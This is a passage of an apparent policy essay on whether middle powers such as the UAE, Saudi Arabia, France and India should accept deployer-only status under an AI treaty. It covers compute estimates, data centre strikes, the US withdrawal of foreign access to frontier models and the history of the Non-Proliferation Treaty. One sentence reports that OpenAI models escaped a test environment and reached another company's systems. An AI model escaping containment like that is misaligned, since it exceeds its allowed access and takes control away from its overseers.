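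OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless calls the project the first partnership in a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". On that description, the UAE's control would depend partly on American agreement. Chatham House views the bargain fairly favourably, arguing that Abu Dhabi gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and used its capital and energy to negotiate good terms. But it warns that alignment with the US is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access.

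G42 may get a more useful option from chips it buys itself. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the speed assumed for Sarvam's cluster, that many chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than 50 times the training compute of K2-V2. However, the authorisation does not guarantee that the chips will be delivered, and the calculation assumes that G42 would put them all in one cluster and stop using them to serve customers.

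### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

The usual argument for keeping compute at home is that a foreign supplier could refuse service. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, exposed Gulf data centres to missiles and drones. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

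In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. The American partnership that gives the UAE access to chips may therefore make the data centre a more attractive target.

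Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Work on the first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller data centres around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished and reports that an executive at a state AI company said construction never stopped.

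Dispersal would hinder training more than inference. If a government spread a gigawatt equally over five sites, a strike that destroyed one would leave 80% of the capacity, and each surviving site could keep answering users' queries independently. A single large training run would be much harder to spread over the five sites, for the same reason that India's scattered chips are hard to combine. Each 200-megawatt site could hold a 2026 frontier training cluster, but would soon be too small for newer ones.

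A strike on a data centre would also destroy its chips, which the UAE could replace only with American permission. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive. An export ban would leave the UAE with its installed chips but make it hard to buy more. A government worried about both risks would want some compute at home and some in a friendly country, which is one possible reason for the UAE to invest in French data centres.

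The strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities, and no country is known to have lost a training run in them, so they are limited evidence about frontier training. They do show that chips at home are not necessarily secure. A government could reduce the risk to inference by keeping a second copy of its system abroad, but the equivalent backup for a frontier training run would be another cluster costing billions of dollars.

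### HUMAIN and ALLaM

Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched the AI company HUMAIN in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, owns it. HUMAIN is supposed to work at every level from data centres to applications. It took over ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi data and AI authority had started.

The authority developed several early ALLaM models by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic and English text. It also trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^23 operations. In August 2025 HUMAIN introduced ALLaM 34B and a chat application that uses it. There is no known public figure for that model's training compute, but if HUMAIN used as many tokens as the Falcon team did for its own 34-billion-parameter model, training would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

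The largest known Saudi model, Metabrain, came from another state company, Aramco. Training it took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about 50 times as many as for the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM. Aramco agreed preliminary terms in October 2025 to buy a minority stake in HUMAIN, which could bring the two efforts closer together. But the teams might still stay separate, and a model for an oil company's own use needs different data from an Arabic chatbot.

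HUMAIN has ordered much more hardware than its models require. The table lists the main announcements, including one that Aramco's digital subsidiary arranged before HUMAIN existed.

| Supplier | Announced | Status or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Five-year plan; US approval for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025 |
| AMD | 500 megawatts of AI computing | Five-year plan |
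| Qualcomm | 200 megawatts of inference chips | Deliveries planned from 2026 |
| Groq | About 19,000 inference chips in Dammam | Groq reported them installed by February 2025 |

The Groq chips are the clearest case of delivered hardware, but developers can't use them to train a frontier model. There is no known public count of the Nvidia chips that HUMAIN has received. The 35,000 approved chips could complete the training run assumed for ALLaM 34B in less than a day and a half. In principle, they could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, so full delivery would give Saudi Arabia enough hardware to make a serious attempt at following the frontier.

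In October 2026 the company expanded its partnership with Nvidia to plan an 84-megawatt project, according to The National, which also reports a target of more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, 84 megawatts would power roughly 47,000 to 65,000 chips, about half of one frontier cluster in 2026. If the power needed for frontier training doubled every year until 2034, one cluster would need 33 to 46 gigawatts by then, far more than the company's target. Power needs probably can't keep doubling for that long, but a capacity target for 2034 is still poor evidence that Saudi Arabia will be able to train a frontier model in that year.

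Most of HUMAIN's plans suggest that it wants to sell inference and rent out data centres. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he wants Saudi Arabia to become the world's third-largest AI provider, after the United States and China. The country could do this by running other companies' models. HUMAIN has bought specialised inference chips, agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, and invested $3 billion in xAI. The minority stake may earn a profit, but it gives Saudi Arabia no right to the weights of xAI's model, Grok.

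Some evidence suggests a wider ambition. When the Public Investment Fund launched HUMAIN, it promised one of the world's most powerful Arabic multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text. HUMAIN also led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, an American developer of video models that plans to train on a 2-gigawatt cluster in Saudi Arabia. Neither project requires HUMAIN to build its own general-purpose frontier model. ALLaM's developers need to stay close enough to the frontier to serve Arabic speakers well, and open-weight models could help them do that.

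This business would depend heavily on how a treaty defined a developer state. If the treaty classified states by where training takes place, Saudi Arabia would have to turn away Luma and any frontier developer that wanted to train there. G42 would face the same problem with the American companies on its campus. If the treaty classified states by who controlled the training, Saudi Arabia and G42 could keep those customers, as long as the United States counted the customers' training runs as its own. The Gulf governments might therefore resist a territorial definition even if they had no plans to train frontier models themselves.

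### France's €109 billion and its public machines

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. Most of it was private money that companies and foreign funds planned to spend over several years. The UAE promised €30–50 billion for a large data centre campus, the Canadian investment company Brookfield €20 billion, the cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion and Amazon €6 billion. These four commitments make up 60–80% of the total, and none of them is French government spending.

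An Emirati-backed data centre campus announced for France is not due to add any compute that either government could use until 2028, when its first part is planned to open. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia chose a site for it at Fouju, south-east of Paris. They planned a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts, with construction beginning in the second half of 2026. Once the campus opens, the UAE would own part of a large data centre beyond the range of the weapons that struck the Gulf, while France would have legal authority over the site.

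France has the electricity for large data centres. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, mainly because of its nuclear power stations. That surplus could have supplied ten 1-gigawatt data centres running all year, at about 8.8 terawatt-hours each. Developers still have to wait for a grid connection, and the French government has tried to shorten the wait by identifying sites that are ready for construction.

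The state's own AI computing is far smaller. Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that the national research agency CNRS operates for French researchers, gained 1,456 H100 chips in an extension that cost about €40 million and opened in 2025. With the usual assumptions:

1,456 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 operations in 100 days

This is the same as the estimate for K2-V2. Jean Zay also has older chips, which would add a little. In 2022 an international group of researchers used 384 of its A100s to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. The training took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, a tenth as many as Falcon-180B. A larger public machine, Alice Recoque, is due to follow as a European joint project with chips from the American company AMD.

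France can therefore train mid-sized models on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the state owns and controls. Its H100s would take about 14 months to match the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and 27 years to match Grok 4's. The French government depends on Mistral for anything close to the frontier.

### Mistral's money and models

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has the strongest record of large training runs of any developer outside the United States and China. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion of this for a stake of about 11%. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected the company's revenue to exceed €1 billion that year.

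The 2025 investment would pay for a single frontier training run in 2026, but not for the experiments needed to prepare for it. However, Mistral raised more than nine times what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in a year. It has enough money to keep developing models that follow behind the frontier, and a growing business to pay for later ones.

Mistral used to rent most of its compute, including from American cloud companies, but it has begun to build its own data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for one at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, which it planned to open by the middle of the year with 13,800 GB300 chips. At the speed assumed for Sarvam's Blackwells, these chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is five times the training compute of Mistral Large 2 but less than a quarter of Grok 4's. Mistral also plans data centres in Sweden,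 so some of its future compute will be outside France.

Mistral's models have grown quickly. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, has 675 billion, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200 chips. Large 4 followed in October 2026 with about 1.05 trillion parameters, a little more than a third as many as Kimi K3.

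Mistral's Large 3 was well behind the frontier when it came out. It scored 38 on version 3 of the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67. Part of the gap arose because the other two models could reason at length before answering and Large 3 could not. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so these scores can't be compared with scores from later versions of the index. Large 4's parameter count doesn't show whether Mistral has closed the gap.

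Mistral's customers may accept a gap in capability if they value control. Chatham House says Mistral has substantial backing from the French government, and the French defence ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. A ministry could keep its own copy of any open-weight model, but Mistral also has staff who can retrain its models when a customer's needs change. A government that only downloads Kimi K3 would have to find its own staff to do this.

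### Who controls the chips

The table compares the main clusters in the three countries. The figures for G42, HUMAIN and Mistral assume that the planned or approved chips arrive and work as one cluster.

| Compute | Operations in 100 days | Who would decide what it trains | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay's H100s | 5.0 × 10^24 | French public research bodies | US government, by refusing replacements |
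| Mistral's first data centre | 1.1 × 10^26 | Mistral | US government, by refusing replacements; lenders |
| HUMAIN's approved GB300s | 2.7 × 10^26 | HUMAIN, within the licence terms | US government, through the licence or by refusing replacements |
| G42's approved GB300s | 2.7 × 10^26 | G42, within the licence terms | US government, through the licence or by refusing replacements |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 3.8–5.3 × 10^26 | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | US government or the operators, directly |

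The clusters that the three governments control most directly are the smallest. France owns Jean Zay's chips and can assign them to any team, but the machine is sized for training models like K2-V2. Stargate UAE could train a model on the scale of Grok 4, but the Emirati government couldn't simply order OpenAI to hand over the cluster. It could try to seize the building in a crisis, but it would then have chips without the operators' software or technical support, and would probably lose access to American suppliers.

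G42's and HUMAIN's own chips are the more realistic basis for a Gulf option. Each company could assign them to a national team, and the UAE already has two groups that have trained models from scratch. The US would still have influence, because a licence holder that started a frontier project against American wishes could lose its next shipment of chips. New US export restrictions in November 2026 targeted companies that use overseas data centres to avoid chip controls. There is less evidence that Saudi Arabia has the necessary skill, although HUMAIN may find it easier to recruit people than to get permission for chips.

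Of the three, France has the best combination of an experienced developer and domestic control. Under the US rule of January 2025 it would have faced no country cap, and no American company operates Jean Zay or acts as an intermediary between Mistral and its chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. But Mistral is a private company with American investors, and the state can't assume that the company's interests will always match France's. The government can block a foreign takeover of a company in a sensitive technology, but it can't prevent the researchers from leaving, as some of Falcon's did.

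## The case for refusing deployer-only status

None of these five governments could start a frontier training run soon without American chips, but most could have a useful model trained at home, and some may be able to do more later. A government in this position could defend refusing deployer-only status like this:

1. Access to the best AI models will matter greatly to a country's economy and security.
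2. A foreign government can withdraw that access.
3. A treaty that put the country in a lower legal class would turn its present disadvantage into a lasting one, and would let the developer states write rules for everyone else.
4. The country should therefore keep its right to develop a frontier model, even if it has no plan to use it.

No government is known to have made this whole argument, since none has been asked to sign such a treaty. Its parts come from researchers and columnists. Nearly every country already depends on foreign frontier models, so it would have reason to worry about losing access to them even without a treaty. That worry becomes a reason not to sign when combined with the claim that the treaty would give deployer-only countries a lower legal status.

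### How much the best models will matter

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that if frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, a country must either own one or live at the mercy of those who do. He admits that critics, including himself, have questioned that premise. In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he predicts that once economies depend on frontier AI, its owners will pull further and further ahead of countries that only buy it. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) mocks the prediction that Europe will be finished within five years unless it gets access to frontier models.

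Part of this disagreement is about what future to expect. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) argues that middle powers should plan around two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios. The paper defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium. The table matches the other three names to the combinations they seem to describe, and its last column is inferred from the two variables.

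| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Loss to a country that is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Very large, and growing quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Large, but with more time to respond |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Small, if new open-weight models keep appearing |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Small |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has models that others can't easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. National security agencies then push to limit who can use the best models, and a country without access would be in serious trouble.

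AI could transform the economy without access to the best models mattering much, if those models are only slightly better than open-weight ones. A ministry that lost an American model could then download an open-weight one and carry on with little disruption. Its main problem would be reorganising its work around AI quickly enough.

The evidence from 2026 fits different scenarios for different kinds of work. Open-weight models are generally only a few months behind, and for translation or office work the premium may be close to zero. Cyber security looks more like Chokepoint World. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one had 18 months earlier. They also report a July test on a simulated company network that would take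 a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same performance. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software. A government could probably do more for its security this year by fixing those than by buying access to a better model. They worry that dependence will become more dangerous as the models improve.

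The treaty itself could increase the frontier premium, because it would leave only American and Chinese companies able to publish the weights of a model near the frontier. If both governments discouraged this, perhaps for security reasons, no French or Indian developer could lawfully publish one instead. A country that expects cheap models to be good enough therefore has some reason to keep other countries free to train them, even if it never trains one itself.

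### The June 2026 withdrawal

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Mythos, and Fable was a more limited version for the public. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, and that less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to both models.

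The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down worldwide. Companies and governments in allied countries got no warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no remedy under their contracts. The US government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

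On 26 June the department authorised release to specific trusted partners. Fable returned to foreign users on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, and the government later lifted the restriction on OpenAI too.

According to Leicht, some governments protested or tried to negotiate. He thought they had wrongly assumed the order was about them. In his account, the administration was worried about cyber security at home, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. In India, a former ambassador to China later cited the episode in The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* as a reason to avoid depending too heavily on American technology.

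Access came back within three weeks, which suggests that a complete cut-off harms the US government as well. But American customers had also lost the models, and that probably increased the pressure to restore them. Once AI companies can reliably tell foreign users from American ones, the government could give a similar order without affecting Americans, and it would have less reason to restore access quickly.

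The domestic motive is somewhat reassuring, because it means Washington was not using access to extract concessions from its allies. Leicht is more pessimistic, because a government that loses access by accident has nothing to offer in return for getting it back, whereas one that has angered Washington can at least change its behaviour.

The motive also suggests when a withdrawal might happen again. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that this kind of capability reportedly prompted the order. If so, the US government is most likely to restrict models when they are far ahead of the alternatives. Suppose a large and a small frontier premium are equally likely, and that a long cut-off would cost Norland 200 in the first case and 20 in the second. If the chance of a cut-off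 is 10% in both cases, the expected loss is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 200 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 11

If the chance is 18% with a large premium and 2% with a small one, the average is still 10%, but the expected loss is higher:

0.5 × 0.18 × 200 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 20 ≈ 18

A government that estimated the two risks separately would therefore underestimate the danger.

Other technologies have shown the same weakness, and not every supplier restored service quickly. Gupta describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in 2022, after Elon Musk decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the White House's request. A supplier's government can also use dependence as leverage without cutting anyone off. The European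 Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

These cases are good evidence that access can disappear, but weaker evidence for keeping the right to develop a frontier model, because that right helps only if a cut-off lasts long enough to train a replacement. In June, a stored copy of an open-weight model would have helped much more.

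### From a gap to a legal rank

Countries sometimes overtake others that once seemed far ahead. Winter-Levy and colleagues mention Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and China, which built infrastructure for electric vehicles in the 2010s. If a treaty in 1980 had reserved advanced chipmaking for the countries then best at it, Taiwan would have had no right to build the industry that American AI companies now depend on.

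Both examples suggest that a treaty's drafters could misjudge which countries will matter in 40 years. A country wrongly classed as deployer-only would need the other parties' agreement to correct the mistake, and the developer states would have a commercial reason to refuse. The examples don't show that India or France is likely to reach the AI frontier, because both are successes and many countries have subsidised an industry and got little for it.

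They might also write the rules that deployers had to follow. C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign policy scholar, raised a version of this fear shortly before the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026. In *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, he says Delhi should welcome any agreement between the two countries that reduces the dangers of AI. But he expects Delhi to worry that their talks on strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. He calls the feared outcome an "AI condominium", meaning joint rule by the two powers, and adds that it could bring discriminatory technology controls. He bases this caution on India's experience of the nuclear order.

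The former ambassador, writing after the meeting, has the same concern about rules on frontier risk. He wants India to insist that such rules be multilateral and to ask for a place in any system for reporting AI incidents. Neither man discusses a ban on frontier training, so their columns are evidence of how Delhi might receive a two-class treaty, but not of an Indian position on one.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

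Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", partly to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

In September the United States and China formally established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both countries expected the next exchange by November. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according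 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

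VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. There is no known report of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Six months of talks have therefore produced no published limit on training in the United States or China, and no restrictions on other countries.

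Countries that rely on open-weight models could lose their main alternative to closed ones through a US-China agreement that doesn't mention them. Bessent has said future sessions of the two countries' AI dialogue might cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a serious agreement on this subject would probably restrict what developers may publish.

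### Rivalry as a protection

Raja Mohan himself thinks the two powers' rivalry and competition for markets could limit any collusion to rule jointly, and could even give countries like India some leverage.

The events of 2026 mostly support him. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The former ambassador reports that China's state newspaper Global Times called an American proposal to slow frontier development a "Cold War script", and he concludes that neither government wants to slow down. China also presents itself as the champion of countries that want cheap access to AI. In September it invited the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to join an AI cooperation organisation it had founded in Shanghai. Its government says the United Nations should have a central role in governing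 AI. These positions would make an openly two-class treaty awkward for Beijing to defend.

But this reply doesn't help anyone who wants middle powers to accept the treaty. The United States and China would have to cooperate closely to make themselves the only developer states. If their rivalry is too strong for joint rule, it is probably too strong for the treaty too. If they do agree on a treaty, Norland can't count on their rivalry to protect it afterwards. Belfield's chip agreement would avoid this problem, because the United States and its allies could start it without China, but excluded countries would then have to worry about an American-led group.

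Rivalry can also lead to restrictions on third countries without any agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Brazilian company could therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Brazil without one. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains such measures by arguing that a great power that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard its frontier systems from third parties as well as from its rival.

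Refusing deployer-only status would preserve Brazil's freedom to respond to that rule by buying chips elsewhere and training its own model. It would not protect Brazil from the rule itself, just as it would not have kept Mythos available in June. The United States can restrict its own exports without Brazil's consent, but it needs that consent to create a legal duty for Brazil not to train.

### Forethought's advice against frontier development

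Many people who share these worries still think middle powers should leave frontier training to others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, expects American companies to develop AI far beyond human ability. It thinks other countries would find it very hard to catch up, and it does not recommend that they try. Its advice is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The United States needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to compete with China, and Forethought thinks they should help and insist on access to frontier models in return.

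Forethought also has an economic argument that access may be enough, which bears on Leicht's fear that owners will leave their customers behind. AI produces most of its value in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and relationships with suppliers. The companies that sell AI might keep only a small part of the gains, especially if several of them compete on price. Most of the factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the gain could go to other countries. If AI companies kept 20% of the gains and 70% of the rest arose abroad, other countries would receive:

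0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

The percentages are invented, and Forethought presents the argument as a hope that depends on both conditions. A treaty could make the first condition less likely to hold, because if it allowed only a few companies to train frontier models, those companies could charge more for their models.

Chatham House agrees that relying on one superpower can be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties, but warns that the country may have to adopt its partner's standards and regulations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* describes not having to win "a race they were never going to win" as an advantage. This advice is probably right for most middle powers today, given the cost of a frontier training run and how much each of the five countries still depends on American chips.

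All of this supports being a deployer as a policy choice. Norland's government could do that in the next budget, without signing anything, by cancelling its frontier programme and spending the money on AI adoption. If training later became much cheaper, or the United States stopped honouring its side of the bargain, a new government could reverse the policy.

Signing would also fit poorly with Forethought's own plan, which depends on leverage over Washington. It suggests that middle powers be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them access, and proposes kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if access stopped. Threatening to train their own model is much weaker, and may not be credible from Norland alone, but it could give a group of countries some leverage. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that India,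 France and Japan could bargain better with both superpowers if they built AI capabilities together.

One implication of Forethought's advice helps the treaty's supporters. If Norland is never going to train a frontier model, its right to do so is worth little, and it could sensibly give up that right in exchange for something it values more. A government that refused a good offer on principle would forgo those benefits to keep an option it didn't expect to use. But this gives Norland no reason to sign without getting something in return.

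Safety is a better reason to sign. Forethought lists disadvantages of a world with many powerful states, including a greater risk of war, more pressure to race ahead with dangerous technology and more difficulty preventing the use of biological weapons. If every new frontier developer adds to these risks, Norland would be exposed to them too, and its own programme would encourage its neighbours to start their own.

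The existing developers also pose risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a substantial share of the near-term danger lies in how companies contain and deploy their models. Rules that apply only to countries without frontier developers would do nothing to reduce that danger. Forethought says that middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance. A government could refuse deployer-only status and still accept a limit on training that applied equally to American and Chinese companies.

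## What earlier two-class treaties offered the restricted states

Most governments have already accepted a lower legal rank in at least one treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bans more than 180 others from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under other agreements, states were asked to give up a useful industry, which is closer to what deployer-only status would mean. These agreements show what governments demanded in return and how well the promises made to them were kept.

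### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. To count as a nuclear-weapon state, a country must have made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a cutoff 18 months before the treaty opened. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and, most recently, China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. The table gives the main terms, taken from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

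| Subject | Five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May not give them to anyone or help other states to get them | May not make or receive them, or seek help in making them |
| Inspections | None required | International safeguards on all civil nuclear material |
| Civil nuclear energy | "Inalienable right" to develop and use it | The same right, with a promise of help from parties able to give it |
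| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | The same |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | The same |

The restricted states improved these terms during the negotiations. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had no end date and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. By January 1968 the two powers had added a duty to negotiate on disarmament, which non-aligned countries wanted, and an initial term of 25 years, which Italy and others had argued for.

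Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an early example of promising access to a technology that the restricted states could not develop themselves. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could lawfully build these, so the treaty promised the restricted states the benefits at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. No restricted state ever received such an explosion, because the five lost interest in the idea and the promise could not ensure that the service would remain available.

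Most states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly because they feared their neighbours would get nuclear weapons. A state that gave up its own option under the treaty got its neighbours' promise to do the same, and inspections to check that they kept it. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive attributes the treaty to the "great concern" caused by the threat of further spread. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ireland, which had no prospect of becoming a nuclear power, had been proposing a ban on further spread since 1958.

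Most states also gave up little by joining the treaty, since they had no weapons programme. American allies could rely on American protection, but some still hesitated. West Germany did not ratify until 1975, and Japan did not until 1976, after it had obtained inspection terms comparable to those of the European Community. Not every state accepted freely. South Korea ratified in 1975, while Washington was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme.

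The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended in 1995. The treaty required its parties to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Indonesia and a group of other states proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have kept some pressure on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, alongside decisions on regular reviews, a nuclear test ban and a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, and the zone doesn't exist. The restricted states had given up the chance to decide periodically whether to renew the treaty in return for political promises, and they could not reverse the extension when those promises went unfulfilled.

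The Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament article has also disappointed the states without nuclear weapons. It requires negotiations but sets no deadline. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but all five of the nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning these weapons, but none of the five has joined it.

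A state may leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The withdrawal clause makes non-nuclear status legally reversible, but a government that used it would alarm its neighbours and risk its supplies of nuclear fuel.

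### India's refusal

India took part in the negotiations and supported a non-proliferation treaty in principle. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned countries proposed UN principles that called for balanced obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Its negotiators argued that if other countries promised not to start making nuclear weapons, the existing nuclear powers should stop making more. The final text banned non-nuclear states from making nuclear weapons but only required talks about ending production by the nuclear powers.

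India also had a security reason to refuse. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, two years before the first Chinese nuclear test. It then sought a security guarantee from the other nuclear powers but got none that it considered reliable. The treaty would have recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and required India to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

India also objected to giving up nuclear explosives for civilian engineering, and when it tested its first device in 1974 it called it a peaceful explosion. The treaty bans such devices because nobody can distinguish them from bombs. After India's tests of 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India had by then shown that it could make weapons, but it had tested too late to join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. Changing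 the cutoff date for testing would take an amendment approved by all five existing nuclear-weapon states, among others.

India refused to join the NPT and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their export rules, and India was largely cut off from international nuclear trade for about three decades. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which agreed to inspections at its civil reactors but kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. India eventually got access to foreign fuel and technology on better terms than the treaty had offered, although the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that no American company has sold it a reactor since 2008.

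This record is suggestive but not conclusive for AI. India objected to its lower rank while also facing a threat from a neighbour, and historians can't easily tell how much each mattered. Both problems would return under a deployer-only treaty with the United States and China as developer states, since China would again be in the upper class.

### The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium

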